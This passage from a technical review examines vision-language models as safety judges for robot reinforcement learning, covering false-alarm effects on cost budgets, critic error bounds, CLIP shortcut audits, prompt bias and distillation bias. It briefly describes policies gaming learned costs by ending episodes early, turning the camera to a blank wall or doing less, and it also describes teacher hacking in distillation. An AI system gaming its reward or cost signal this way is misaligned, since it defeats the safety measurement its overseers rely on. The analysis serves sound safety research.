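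Giving the models more frames didn't help either. Tabbara and colleagues also tested 276 windows of ten consecutive frames, counting a window as a failure if any of its frames showed one. Always answering "failure" would have been right 68.5% of the time, but the best model was right only 54.7% of the time. This makes replacing many frame labels with one video label look discouraging, at least with these models and prompts.

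Part of the problem seems to be basic perception. When Tabbara and colleagues asked models which object the gripper was holding and which was nearest to it, Gemini was right 74.2% and 73.0% of the time, respectively. No other model exceeded 53% on either question. A model that can't identify the object in the gripper will have trouble detecting that the object is pressing against the wine bottle.

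Tabbara and colleagues concluded that VLMs might serve as weak annotators but were not yet reliable enough to define failure for a safety filter. They trained their critic on the simulator's distances instead, so the critic's results are not evidence about VLM labels.

Accuracy is similarly uneven when VLMs assign rewards. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 robot episodes, all with human-checked labels, and concluded that no model excelled across tasks. Each model watched an episode and scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.28 points in one subset of the data and 1.37 in another, and Gemini 3 Pro's average error ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. An engineer therefore can't assume that a judge that is accurate on one robot will be as accurate on another.

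Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning can improve a judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 45,000 scored episodes, which reduced its average error from 0.89 to 0.67, the lowest of the 22. Most of the available recordings showed successes, so they created artificial failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. A 4B model had an error of 1.45 when trained without these failures and 0.85 when trained with them. A safety judge would probably need failures in its training data at least as much, but cutting a video of safe behavior short can't produce a safety failure such as a broken glass.

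### How false alarms use up a budget

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a safety budget impossible to meet. The following calculation only requires counting steps and is not from the cited papers.

Suppose an episode has T steps, of which N are truly unsafe, and the cost model outputs 1 for each step it flags and 0 otherwise. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of unsafe steps that it flags, and let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of safe steps that it flags. The average learned cost is

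learned cost = TPR × N + FPR × (T − N)

In an episode of 1,000 steps, 10 of them unsafe, a cost model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags, on average, 8 unsafe steps and 49.5 safe ones, so the learned cost is 57.5 instead of 10. A perfectly safe policy would still have a learned cost of 50, and so would exceed a budget of 25.

The Lagrange multiplier then keeps rising. With *SafeDojo*'s step size of 0.05, it would increase by at least 1.25 after every batch, even if the robot never touched anything. The cost term would eventually outweigh the reward, and training would push the policy to reduce alarms in other ways. The policy could end episodes early, since an episode of 500 safe steps has a learned cost of exactly 25. It could also turn the camera towards a blank wall, where false alarms may be rarer.

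Even when the costs are correct, a policy can lower its total cost by doing less. The racing experiments in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* based cost on real barrier contacts. No policy completed the route, and lower costs were largely due to travelling less distance. False alarms strengthen the incentive to do less because they make every extra step add to the expected cost.

The rates in this example are not unusually bad. With Gemini's single-frame TPR of 0.564 and FPR of 0.048, a safe 1,000-step episode would have a learned cost of 48. Ten unsafe steps would raise it only to about 53. A safe policy would stay within a budget of 25 only if the FPR were at most 0.025. If the model outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the same formula applies, with TPR and FPR replaced by the average scores for unsafe and safe steps, respectively.

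If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

N = (learned cost − FPR × T) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (57.5 − 50) / 0.75 = 10, the correct value. Equivalently, an engineer could keep the learned cost and raise the budget, so that a true budget of 25 becomes 50 + 0.75 × 25 = 68.75. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* makes a related point about signals that affect training only through the multiplier. If such a signal's average is a fixed multiple of the true cost plus a constant, it only changes the effective budget and adds no information about individual states.

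The correction depends on TPR and FPR staying the same, but they probably won't as the policy changes. The table shows three ways the example could change while the engineer keeps using the original rates.

| What changes | True unsafe steps | Learned cost | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 57.5 | 10 |
| The robot keeps to open floor, and FPR falls to 0.03 | 10 | 37.7 | −16.4 |
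| The robot works among clutter, and FPR rises to 0.08 | 10 | 87.2 | 49.6 |
| The policy finds violations that the model misses, and TPR falls to 0.4 | 30 | 60.5 | 14 |

In the last row, the dangerous case, the robot exceeds its true budget of 25, but the corrected estimate is only 14, so the multiplier falls and training puts less weight on safety. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward this case because missed violations add nothing to the learned cost.

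The correction also requires very accurate estimates of the error rates. An FPR estimated from 500 safe frames labeled by people or sensors has a standard error of about 0.01, which corresponds to 13 steps in the corrected estimate. Reducing that to 2 steps would take about 21,000 safe frames. When the judge's labels are close to chance, with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the same 0.01 error in the FPR shifts the estimate by about 100 steps.

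For these reasons, the budget should be based on a direct count of accidents wherever one is available, for example from a contact sensor. The learned cost can still help the policy identify which actions led to the accidents.

### How a wrong margin spreads through a critic

A critic combines many labels into each prediction, so its design determines how much label errors matter. The two bounds below follow from the update rules given earlier and, again, are not from the cited papers.

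Suppose every safety margin from the judge is within ε of the true margin. The cost is max(0, −margin), so each cost is also within ε of the true cost. A critic that sums discounted future costs can accumulate this error at every step:

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, the total can be wrong by 1 when γ = 0.9 and by 10 when γ = 0.99.

The Hamilton-Jacobi critic uses Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, next Q). Let e be its largest error in any state. The margin ℓ is wrong by at most ε and the next Q by at most e. Taking the minimum of two numbers can't produce an error larger than the larger of their two errors, so

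e ≤ (1 − γ)ε + γ max(ε, e)

If e were larger than ε, this would become e ≤ (1 − γ)ε + γe, which simplifies to e ≤ ε. That is a contradiction, so e is at most ε for any discount factor.

Suppose a robot is parked with a true margin of 0.05, but the judge gives −0.05 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the summed cost is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 when it should be zero. The Hamilton-Jacobi value is −0.05 when it should be 0.05. This error is much smaller, but the sign is still wrong, so ShieldVLA's gate would treat the parked robot as unsafe.

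The bound suggests setting the gate's threshold δ to at least ε. With a fully trained critic, the gate then won't pass a truly unsafe action as safe, because an action with a negative true value has a predicted value below ε. However, the gate will also flag some safe actions with true values of up to δ + ε. The safety guarantee requires a bound on the judge's worst error, and the evidence above gives no reason to think that this error is small.

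The Hamilton-Jacobi critic is particularly sensitive to isolated labeling errors. Suppose a robot with a true margin of 0.8 drives through a doorway, and the judge wrongly gives a single frame there a margin of −0.5. The critic's value for that frame is −0.5, even though every later frame is safe. If the robot can't avoid the doorway, or if the critic evaluates the current policy and that policy goes through it, a fully trained critic with γ = 0.99 also gives the 48 steps before that frame the same negative values that a permanent failure would.

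The false alarm affects the summed critic less, adding at most 0.5 to its prediction, whereas a permanent failure with the same margin would add 50. The Hamilton-Jacobi critic is also less affected if the robot has another route and the critic assumes the best available action. Only actions that commit the robot to the doorway would then get a negative value, so the robot would avoid a safe doorway.

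Random errors also affect the two critics differently. Errors above and below the true value tend to cancel in a sum, but a minimum tends to select a label that is too low. If 50 frames all have a true margin of 0.5 and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest of the 50 labels will be about 0.05 on average. A network that learns from many similar frames will smooth out some of this noise, but not errors that the judge repeats on similar images. Tayal and Nambi ran their judge with deterministic decoding, so identical frames always got identical scores.

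### Do more accurate labels produce better policies?

More accurate reward models appear to produce better policies. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward models of varying accuracy, and accuracy correlated strongly with the final policy's performance (r = 0.83). They then trained a real arm to move a toy monkey and open a drawer, using different sources of reward and running 20 trials for each result.

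| Source of reward | Moving the toy | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Their fine-tuned 8B model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A robot's success rate depends directly on whether the reward recognises success. Its safety may depend less on the accuracy of the cost labels, because a policy could become safer just by moving more cautiously. Three comparisons by Tayal and Nambi give mixed evidence on this.

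The first replaced the judge's graded margins with binary collision labels from the simulator. The earlier comparison of success rates and costs looks different given the training budgets.

| Task | Cost budget | Cost with collision labels | Cost with judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 3.0 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 2.32 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 8.67 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
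| Tabletop reaching | 2.0 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The average cost stayed within the budget on all four tasks with collision labels, but on only two with the judge's labels. On the other two, the judge's labels produced more violation-free successes than collision labels did (0.54 against 0.31 on TurtleBot-Nav and 0.45 against 0.25 on tabletop reaching). Tayal and Nambi explain that collision labels carry no information about distance, so the gate flags too many states and the policy becomes overly conservative.

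The margins, +1 for safe frames and −5 for collisions, may be just as important. With TurtleBot-Nav's discount factor of 0.95, a fully trained critic would give negative values to the last 34 steps (3.4 seconds) before a collision. The robot can travel 3.4 metres in that time, more than half the width of its 6.4-metre arena. A collision margin of −1 would reduce the 34 steps to 13. The timid behaviour could therefore come from the −5 margin, and the experiment can't show whether grading the labels helped.

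In the toy driving task, Tayal and Nambi compared the judge's labels with margins computed from the true distance. Training with the true margins gave a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 for the judge's labels. The difference in success is about as large as the variation between training runs (0.05), and the difference in cost is smaller than that variation (0.43). This is the best evidence that a judge's labels can be good enough.

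This may not apply to harder tasks. The toy car's camera looks straight down on a few circular obstacles, so the judge can read the distance directly from the image. Tayal and Nambi don't report an AUROC for this task, and it could be much higher than on TurtleBot-Nav, where the camera is on the robot. They acknowledge that they could measure the effect of label errors this way only on the toy task.

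On TurtleBot-Nav, the policy that learned from the 2B judge had a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59, while the policy that learned from the 8B judge had a success rate of 0.54 and a cost of 6.90. The evaluation used 50 episodes, so the difference in success is a single episode. The cost difference of 0.69 could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

But the 2B judge ranked the difficult frames no better than chance, and a policy trained on its labels still did much better than SafeVLA (0.34 and 14.6). If ShieldVLA's advantage came from better labels, a much worse judge should have removed more of it.

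### What could near-chance labels have contributed?

The labels may have been better than the AUROC suggests. The test covered only frames near the obstacle's boundary, but the critic could learn something useful from a judge that can distinguish "far away" from "close". The critic also combines labels from many frames, so its ranking of states could be better than the judge's ranking of single images.

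The gate may also make the policy cautious regardless of the labels. A rough estimate for household navigation shows how. It assumes that severity scores for frames from safe and unsafe episodes follow bell curves of equal width, which overlap enough to give the reported AUROC of 0.548. A logistic fit that weights the two groups equally would then give average margins of about +0.015 and −0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.17 in each group. About 60% of all frames would have margins below the gate's threshold of 0.05.

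A fully trained critic would flag even more frames, because its value is never higher than the present margin. On flagged frames, the policy ignores the reward and learns only to raise the critic's value. It might slow down or stay closer to its pretrained behaviour, and either change could reduce collisions. This is only an estimate, and Tayal and Nambi don't report how often the gate flagged a frame, which would be easy to log and would help settle the question.

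Real accidents could also have affected training through the strength of the recovery update, which rises when the average cost per episode exceeds the budget. If that cost came from the simulator, real collisions would have strengthened the update even when the judge missed them. The paper states that one outcome bit per episode was the only ground truth used in training for the household tasks, but it doesn't say this about TurtleBot-Nav.

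*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* shows that safety can improve without an informative signal. Adding CLIP scores to training cut the share of episodes with very high costs from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest driving setting, but that share rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. No CLIP score rose before collisions on the racing track, where the researchers looked for advance warning. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from inactivity, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

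A control with uninformative labels is needed to separate these explanations. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* includes one for CLIP, in which a constant did about as well as the real score. Tayal and Nambi report no such control. They could shuffle the judge's margins across all frames and retrain the policy with everything else unchanged. Shuffling would keep the same set of values but remove any connection to the images. They could also give every frame the average margin.

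In both versions, a critic trained on shuffled or constant labels will predict nearly the same value everywhere, so the gate may flag every frame or none. A fair comparison therefore also needs a gate that flags random frames as often as the real one does. If a policy trained with the random gate is as safe as ShieldVLA, the benefit comes from how often the gate interrupts reward learning rather than from which frames it flags.

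Shuffling the margins only within each episode would be a narrower test, because it would preserve which episodes the judge rated dangerous but not when the danger occurred. If the policy did as well with the shuffled labels as with the originals, the judge's per-frame scores would add little, and one score per episode might be enough.

One training run on TurtleBot-Nav takes about eight hours on eight GPUs, so three control runs with fully shuffled labels and three with the random gate would take only about two days. If costs varied between runs as much as ShieldVLA's did, three runs of each version would be enough to detect a difference of about 1 in average cost. The gap between SafeVLA and ShieldVLA on this task is 7.7, so the experiment could show whether the judge's labels account for most of it.

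## Does the student inherit or amplify the judge's biases?

A student largely averages out the judge's random errors during training. But it copies errors that the judge makes on every scene of a certain kind, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from correct labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two judges label the same 10,000 kitchen frames. In 500 of them the robot is about to break something or touch an exposed blade, and the other 9,500 are safe. Of the safe frames, 950 show knives in a closed block. Each judge flags all 500 unsafe frames and raises 950 false alarms, so each is right 90.5% of the time. The first judge's false alarms fall on a random tenth of the safe frames, while the second judge's fall on the 950 closed-block frames because it flags every knife.

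If a student trained with cross-entropy doesn't memorise individual frames, its score for a frame is roughly the share of similar frames that the judge flagged. The first judge's student gives safe frames about 0.1 and unsafe frames about 1.0, so it makes no errors with a threshold of 0.5. The second judge's student gives closed-block frames 1.0 and repeats all 950 false alarms, and more labels from that judge wouldn't correct them. A robot trained on this student's scores would learn to stay away from the knife block. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) likewise describes how a teacher can remove noise from labels, but a student trained to match it also learns its systematic errors.

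Random errors still use up a safety budget because an output of 0.1 on each of 9,500 safe frames adds 950 to the total cost, as much as the closed block does.

Agreement with the judge ranks these two students in the wrong order. The accurate one agrees with its judge on 90.5% of frames and the biased one on 100%. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) expresses the problem as an identity. If t₀ is the true cost of a frame, t the judge's label and s the student's output, then

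½E[(t₀ − s)²] − ½E[(t − s)²] = ½E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

The left side is the student's true error minus its imitation error. When the student copies the judge perfectly, s equals t, the last term is zero, and the difference is the judge's own error. On the closed-block frames, the imitation error is 0 and the true error is 0.5. On the first judge's safe frames, the imitation error is 0.045 but the true error is only 0.005. Developers therefore can't detect a biased judge from the training loss, and the paper concludes that they have to assess the judge separately.

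### What a CLIP safety score responds to

When a closed knife block is wrongly flagged as a hazard, the error is easy to recognise once someone looks at the frames. Other systematic errors are harder to spot because the scores seem reasonable. Tetteh and Fleming had earlier proposed CLIP scores as an early warning for a simulated racing car. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, they tested what such a score responds to.

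Their scorer compares each frame with four safe captions, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four danger captions, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average similarity to the safe captions minus the average similarity to the danger captions gives a margin m, which a formula turns into a confidence between 0 and 1:

κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|

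Margins of 0.02 and −0.02 both give a confidence of 0.76. But the margin was positive on 99% of steps from the driver's-eye camera, so a fall in confidence there nearly always meant a fall in the margin.

The policies driving the car never received the score, so it could not have influenced their behaviour. Three policies drove 180 episodes with 130 isolated contacts, each preceded by at least 20 contact-free steps. Tetteh and Fleming compared the frames before each contact with contact-free frames from the same episode. Confidence was about 0.16 lower from roughly 20 steps before contact and did not fall further as the contact approached.

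An approaching barrier doesn't fully explain the drop. It was still between 0.13 and 0.15 when pre-contact frames were compared only with contact-free frames that had similar hazard geometry, measured by the distance and direction of the nearest barrier and the time to contact. The score therefore contains some information about coming contacts that these measures don't explain.

CLIP may be responding to something else about the approaching barrier, or a car drifting off its line may produce a view that looks less like a racing car on a track, the scene the captions share. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, but only 0.34 when it was near, with an interval that included zero. A hazard detector should show the opposite pattern, although Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference between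 the two drops.

They then changed the captions and rescored the same frames. The table shows how the average similarity to each set changed before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact | Correlation with original safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe | Centred on the track, driving safely | −0.53 | 1.00 |
| Negated safe | Not centred, not driving safely | −0.51 | 0.95 |
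| Absurd | The racing car is made of cheese | −0.36 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | A bowl of fruit on a table | +0.44 | −0.26 |
| Original danger | About to crash into the barrier | −0.23 | 0.90 |

The intervals for the absurd and danger sets include zero, but negating the safe captions changed almost nothing, which is strong evidence against hazard detection. Only captions about a different scene reversed the effect.

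Two further checks gave similar results. Using nine policies, Tetteh and Fleming scored frames by their average similarity to all eight captions, without separating safe captions from danger captions, and this kept 73% of the effect. They also tried all 70 ways of splitting the captions into two groups of four. The intended split ranked third, so it adds some information, but two splits that mixed safe and danger captions produced a larger drop.

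The camera's viewpoint mattered as much as the wording. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same driving moments from four viewpoints, this time with ten policies. The drop was 0.45 standard deviations from the driver's seat, 0.14 from a camera following the car, and 0.08 and 0.05 from two overhead cameras. Only the driver's-seat drop was distinguishable from zero.

The driver's-eye view did not work best in other simulated tasks, contrary to prediction. In PointGoal1, where a robot has to avoid flat hazard zones on the floor, only the overhead views showed a drop. In CarButton1, three of the four views did. The top-down view in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, showed no drop across 416 contacts. Making the PointGoal1 hazards taller, so that a ground-level camera could show them better, did not produce the predicted shift towards that camera. An engineer therefore has to test each combination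 of task and camera.

### The Qwen result and the constant control

CLIP is a much simpler model than the judges that Tayal and Nambi use. The audit also tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM that generates text and is therefore closer to those judges. For each caption, Tetteh and Fleming asked the model whether the image showed it and recorded the probability of "yes". The table includes the original CLIP model and a larger one for comparison.

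| Model | Captions | Safe score | Danger score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Original eight | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.85 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original eight | +0.14 | +0.84 | −0.71 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original eight | −0.59 | +0.29 | −0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two short labels | −0.41 | +0.23 | −0.35 |

Qwen's danger score rose before contact, as it should, but the strength of this result depended on which comparison frames were used. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of frames, the rise was distinguishable from zero in 72% of them with the eight captions and in only 51% with the two short labels. The rise for the larger CLIP model, which doesn't generate text, was distinguishable every time, so generating text doesn't seem to explain the difference. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference mainly to how distinct the captions are in each model's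 text encoding. The smaller CLIP model encodes safe captions as close to danger captions as to each other.

They did not test Qwen with negated or unrelated captions, so the experiment can't show whether it detects hazards or uses the same shortcut as CLIP. The same uncertainty applies to Tayal and Nambi's judge, a newer Qwen model with much more detailed prompts.

The audit also trained new policies on MetaDrive's hardest setting, using the confidence to scale a small reward bonus. The catastrophe rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget, was 28.1% without a VLM, 19.2% with the real confidence, 17.6% with the confidence fixed at 0.85, and 21.0% with confidence values replayed from a different episode. The fixed value had a lower rate than the version without a VLM (p = 0.036), but the difference was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. The difference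 between the fixed and real values could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that frame-by-frame confidence wasn't needed for the gain, but the control may have left some image information in the bonus. In the companion study described next, the bonus is the confidence multiplied by the frame's similarity to the safe captions. If the audit used the same bonus, it would still vary with the image even when the confidence was held constant. A stricter control would hold the whole bonus constant.

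### CLIP signals in constrained training

The companion study by the same two researchers, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, compares policies trained with and without the CLIP signals. MetaDrive's Easy, Medium and Hard settings differ in traffic density and map size. In Bullet Car-Reach, a simulated car has to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophe rate without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change (points) |
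|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

On Hard, nine of the ten matched runs improved. The size of the improvement is uncertain because retraining the same configuration changed the overall rate by about 8 points. Part of the improvement may come from policies that drive less. The confidence was almost constant on Hard, with a median between 0.90 and 0.98, which fits the audit's later finding that a fixed value worked about as well. Tetteh and Fleming found no cause for the worse result on Easy.

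The danger score could also have improved safety by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, but its contribution was far too small. It never exceeded 0.005 across 8,572 rounds of training, while the typical gap between cost and budget was about 15.

To look for advance warning, Tetteh and Fleming returned to the racing track and tested whether each score was higher when a contact would follow within 1 to 40 steps. All 96 AUROC values were below 0.5, so every score tended to be lower before contact.

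The danger score clearly failed here, because it fell when it should have risen. A fall in the safe score could still serve as a warning if the sign were reversed. After adjustment for differences between episodes, its AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.47, which becomes 0.53 to 0.68 when reversed. This signal is weak, but it is consistent with the drop that the audit found. There is no evidence that advance warning produced the improvement on Hard, because the companion study did not measure lead time on MetaDrive and the audit found no clear change before contact in MetaDrive's top-down view.

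Neither study trained a student, so this is an inference, but a student fitted to these scores would probably learn the same shortcut. It would learn to predict slightly lower cost before a crash if trained on the danger score, and to recognise racetracks if trained on the safe score. That may be easy for a small network to learn, because even the image's edge density changed before contact, by about two-thirds as much as the CLIP margin. The student could then agree closely with CLIP on held-out frames and still give the robot almost no information about barriers.

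### A prompt that presupposes an accident

The engineer's prompt can also introduce bias. Tayal and Nambi's household prompt states that the simulator has detected a violation, which is harmless only if every frame the judge receives shows one.

The paper indicates that the judge received all kinds of frames. The method section describes scoring every frame of the recorded episodes, and the paper mentions no step that selects frames with violations. The household navigation check, which the paper says used this prompt, took every second frame from 200 episodes, for a total of 9,344 frames.

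The sentence must then have been false for nearly all of them. The frame count implies about 93 steps per episode, and the recordings came from a policy trained with the Lagrangian method. If that policy's average cost per episode was the 1.82 that Tayal and Nambi report for SafeVLA on this task, and each violation adds 1 to the cost, at most about 2% of steps contained a violation.

How much this matters depends on whether the sentence affects all frames equally. If it adds 3 points to every severity score, the logistic fit lowers b by 3a and the margins stay the same. But it may have no effect on a bare corridor and a large one on a shelf of glassware. Suppose it leads the judge to score FRAGILE at 0.6 instead of 0.3 whenever glasses are in view. FRAGILE has a weight of 4, so severity rises by 1.2 in those frames only. Calibration can't undo that, and a student would learn that glassware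 is dangerous at any distance.

Nobody has measured the effect of the false statement. Rescoring all 9,344 frames without it would measure that effect and show whether it contributed to the judge's poor AUROC of 0.548 on these frames. At Tayal and Nambi's labelling speed, this would take about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows that prompts can have large effects in a different setting, where a language model judges answers to questions about videos. When the example verdicts in the prompt leaned towards acceptance, the judge accepted about 82% of answers on two datasets, 27 and 16 points above its average with other sets of examples. An equally strong lean towards rejection had almost no effect on one of the datasets, where the judge accepted 58.0% of answers and people accepted 56.5%.

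If calling a frame safe works like accepting an answer, a prompt full of safe examples could make the judge miss many unsafe frames. This is a guess, and the household prompt differs in that it makes a false statement instead of giving unbalanced examples. Still, the result suggests that engineers should measure the direction of a prompt's effect, since the opposite wording may not have the opposite effect.

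### When distillation makes a bias worse

A student inherits a bias if it makes an error as often as the judge does, and amplifies the bias if it makes the error more often. Averaging over the judge's labels removes random errors, but it can also amplify a bias. Suppose the judge misses 60% of glasses standing half over a table edge, and which ones it misses depends on reflections that are invisible in the student's low-resolution input. The student then predicts a hazard probability of about 0.4 for every such glass, so with a threshold of 0.5 it misses all of them. Using the 0.4 directly as a cost, or lowering the threshold below it, avoids this.

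The best measurements come from ordinary classification. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with the same models trained only on the true labels. The table shows how distillation changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | Overall | Weakest or rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, student the same size as teacher | +0.42 | −2.60 (ten worst classes) |
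| ImageNet photographs, smaller student | +0.15 | −3.60 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 images | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst class) |
| Income prediction from census records | +3.10 | −5.94 (Asian men), −2.38 (Black women) |

Distillation improved overall accuracy in every row but reduced accuracy for the weakest groups in four of the five rows. Lukasik and colleagues trace the harm to groups on which the teacher is confidently wrong. On the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, they sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the correct one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher on those groups. When they ran the same test on the simpler CIFAR-10, the worst class improved by 4.4 points, so rarity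 alone doesn't predict the harm.

Later work points the same way. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students became more biased than their teachers after distillation, and that a larger teacher did not guarantee a less biased student. *PCoreSet* (2025) studied small classifiers that learn from a VLM together with some true labels. Its analysis gives a simple formula for a group of images on which the VLM makes the same kind of prediction:

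student's prediction = w × true label + (1 − w) × VLM's prediction

Here w is the weight on the true labels. If the VLM gives closed knife blocks a danger score of 0.9 and their true label is 0, the student's score is 0.45 with w = 0.5 and 0.72 with w = 0.2. A student that learns only from the judge has w = 0 and inherits the full 0.9.

Bias can also grow during training. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found that a student trained on a fixed set of examples can imitate its teacher so closely that it gets worse at the real task. Generating new examples during training largely prevented this, and they identified data diversity as the main factor. Most of the cost models described earlier learn from a fixed set of recordings, so they may have the same problem.

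New examples don't fully solve the problem, because a student that generates its own examples can influence the teacher's answers. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), language models began repeating themselves, and sixteen repetitions reduced the measured disagreement between teacher and student by a factor of 63 without improving reasoning. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that settled on a narrow set of bad behaviours that its teacher happened to prefer. A robot policy might similarly turn its camera to a wall, where judge and student agree that nothing is wrong.

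No study of robot cost models appears to have measured whether the student amplifies the judge's biases. Tayal and Nambi, Qu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all trained small networks on a VLM's scores, but none compared the judge's and the student's errors for each kind of hazard. SafeVLA's simulator would be a good place to make this comparison, since it records which of five safety rules the robot has broken.

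### Remedies and their limits

Named rubrics make a bias easier to locate. The household prompt's DANGER rubric lists sharp items and gives a score of 0.3 for being near a dangerous object without touching it. With a weight of 5, a closed knife block beside the arm could add 1.5 to severity even when the judge follows the instructions exactly. An engineer who notices this can rewrite the rubric to require an exposed blade, but the negated captions suggest that a model may ignore the changed words. Rescoring a few dozen closed-block frames would show whether the edit worked.

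Outcome labels record whether an episode ended in an accident, so they don't depend on the judge. Tayal and Nambi's calibration uses them to fit only two numbers, which can correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall. It can't tell a closed block from an exposed blade if both get a severity of 9, because they then get the same margin. Fitting a separate weight for each rubric would help when a whole rubric fails to predict accidents, but lowering the weight of DANGER would affect exposed blades too. The labels can also add their own bias if accidents are more common in cluttered rooms, because clutter then predicts danger even when the robot is standing still.

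**Using several judges** helps less when they tend to make the same errors. If all of them wrongly flag closed knife blocks as unsafe, the majority vote will too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably improve language-model judges, because their errors were related, and it models the effect with a standard formula for correlated votes. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If their votes have a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives 81.6%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives one reason for such correlations: many models learn from other models' outputs.

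Randomising the order of images helps with position bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that accept images can change their preference when two candidate answers swap places. In the language-only study *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts. If judges have a similar bias when they compare two camera frames, showing the frames in random order turns a systematic error into a random one, which the student can average out.

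The most direct remedy is **a small set of true labels** from people or a simulator, but mixing them into the training data does little. Suppose 950 closed-block frames carry the judge's "unsafe" label and a person labels another 50 as safe. The student's output for closed blocks falls only from 1 to 0.95. To bring it down to 0.5, each human label would have to count 19 times as much as one of the judge's.

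A better use of the small set is to decide where to trust the judge. Lukasik and colleagues weight the teacher's labels separately for each class. The weight is the teacher's average probability for the correct label minus its average for the wrong ones, or zero if that is negative. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, a judge that gives the correct one 0.9 on average gets a weight of 0.8, and one that gives it 0.3 gets zero. On CIFAR-100 with rare classes, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.87% to 4.20%, compared with 2.33% for training on true labels alone. But where the weight is low, the student learns from true labels instead, and a robot project may have hardly any. An engineer would also have to assign weights by hazard, because the closed block and the empty counter are both "safe" and would otherwise share a weight.

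The small set must also contain the relevant mistakes. In the kitchen example, 950 of the second judge's 1,450 flags are for closed knife blocks, so a person who looks at 20 flagged frames will see about 13 of them. Misses are much harder to find. If the judge had also missed 50 of the 500 unsafe frames, they would be among 8,600 unflagged frames, and a random sample of 100 of those would have a more than 50% chance of containing none of the misses. Contact sensors and simulator logs can identify the frames just before an accident, which are the most useful ones for a person to review.

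## How does the student behave on scenes unlike its training labels?

A judge can recognise a wine glass in most kitchens because it was trained on much of the web, but a student learns about glasses only from the frames the judge labelled. If those frames all show clear glasses on a white counter, the labels don't determine the student's score for a blue glass on a dark counter. A scene can also be new because the robot's policy has changed and reaches different states, or because someone has applied the cost model to a different task, robot or hazard.

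### New colours and lighting

Tayal and Nambi tested trained policies in scenes with altered colours and lighting, without retraining. In TurtleBot-Nav, the new colours were purple, teal and dark green, and the new lighting was dim or warm. They made similar changes to the two household tasks and ran 200 episodes for each variant. Each cell gives the violation-free success rate, then the average cost per episode.

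| Task and method | Original | New colours | New lighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav, SafeVLA | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.29 / 22.6 | 0.30 / 22.7 | 0.30 / 22.7 |
| TurtleBot-Nav, ShieldVLA | 0.54 / 6.9 | 0.51 / 7.8 | 0.59 / 5.7 | 0.51 / 10.7 |
| Household navigation, SafeVLA | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.54 / 3.42 | 0.59 / 2.33 | 0.56 / 3.27 |
| Household navigation, ShieldVLA | 0.68 / 1.44 | 0.70 / 1.17 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
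| Household fetching, SafeVLA | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.31 / 15.1 | 0.32 / 8.33 | 0.30 / 12.66 |
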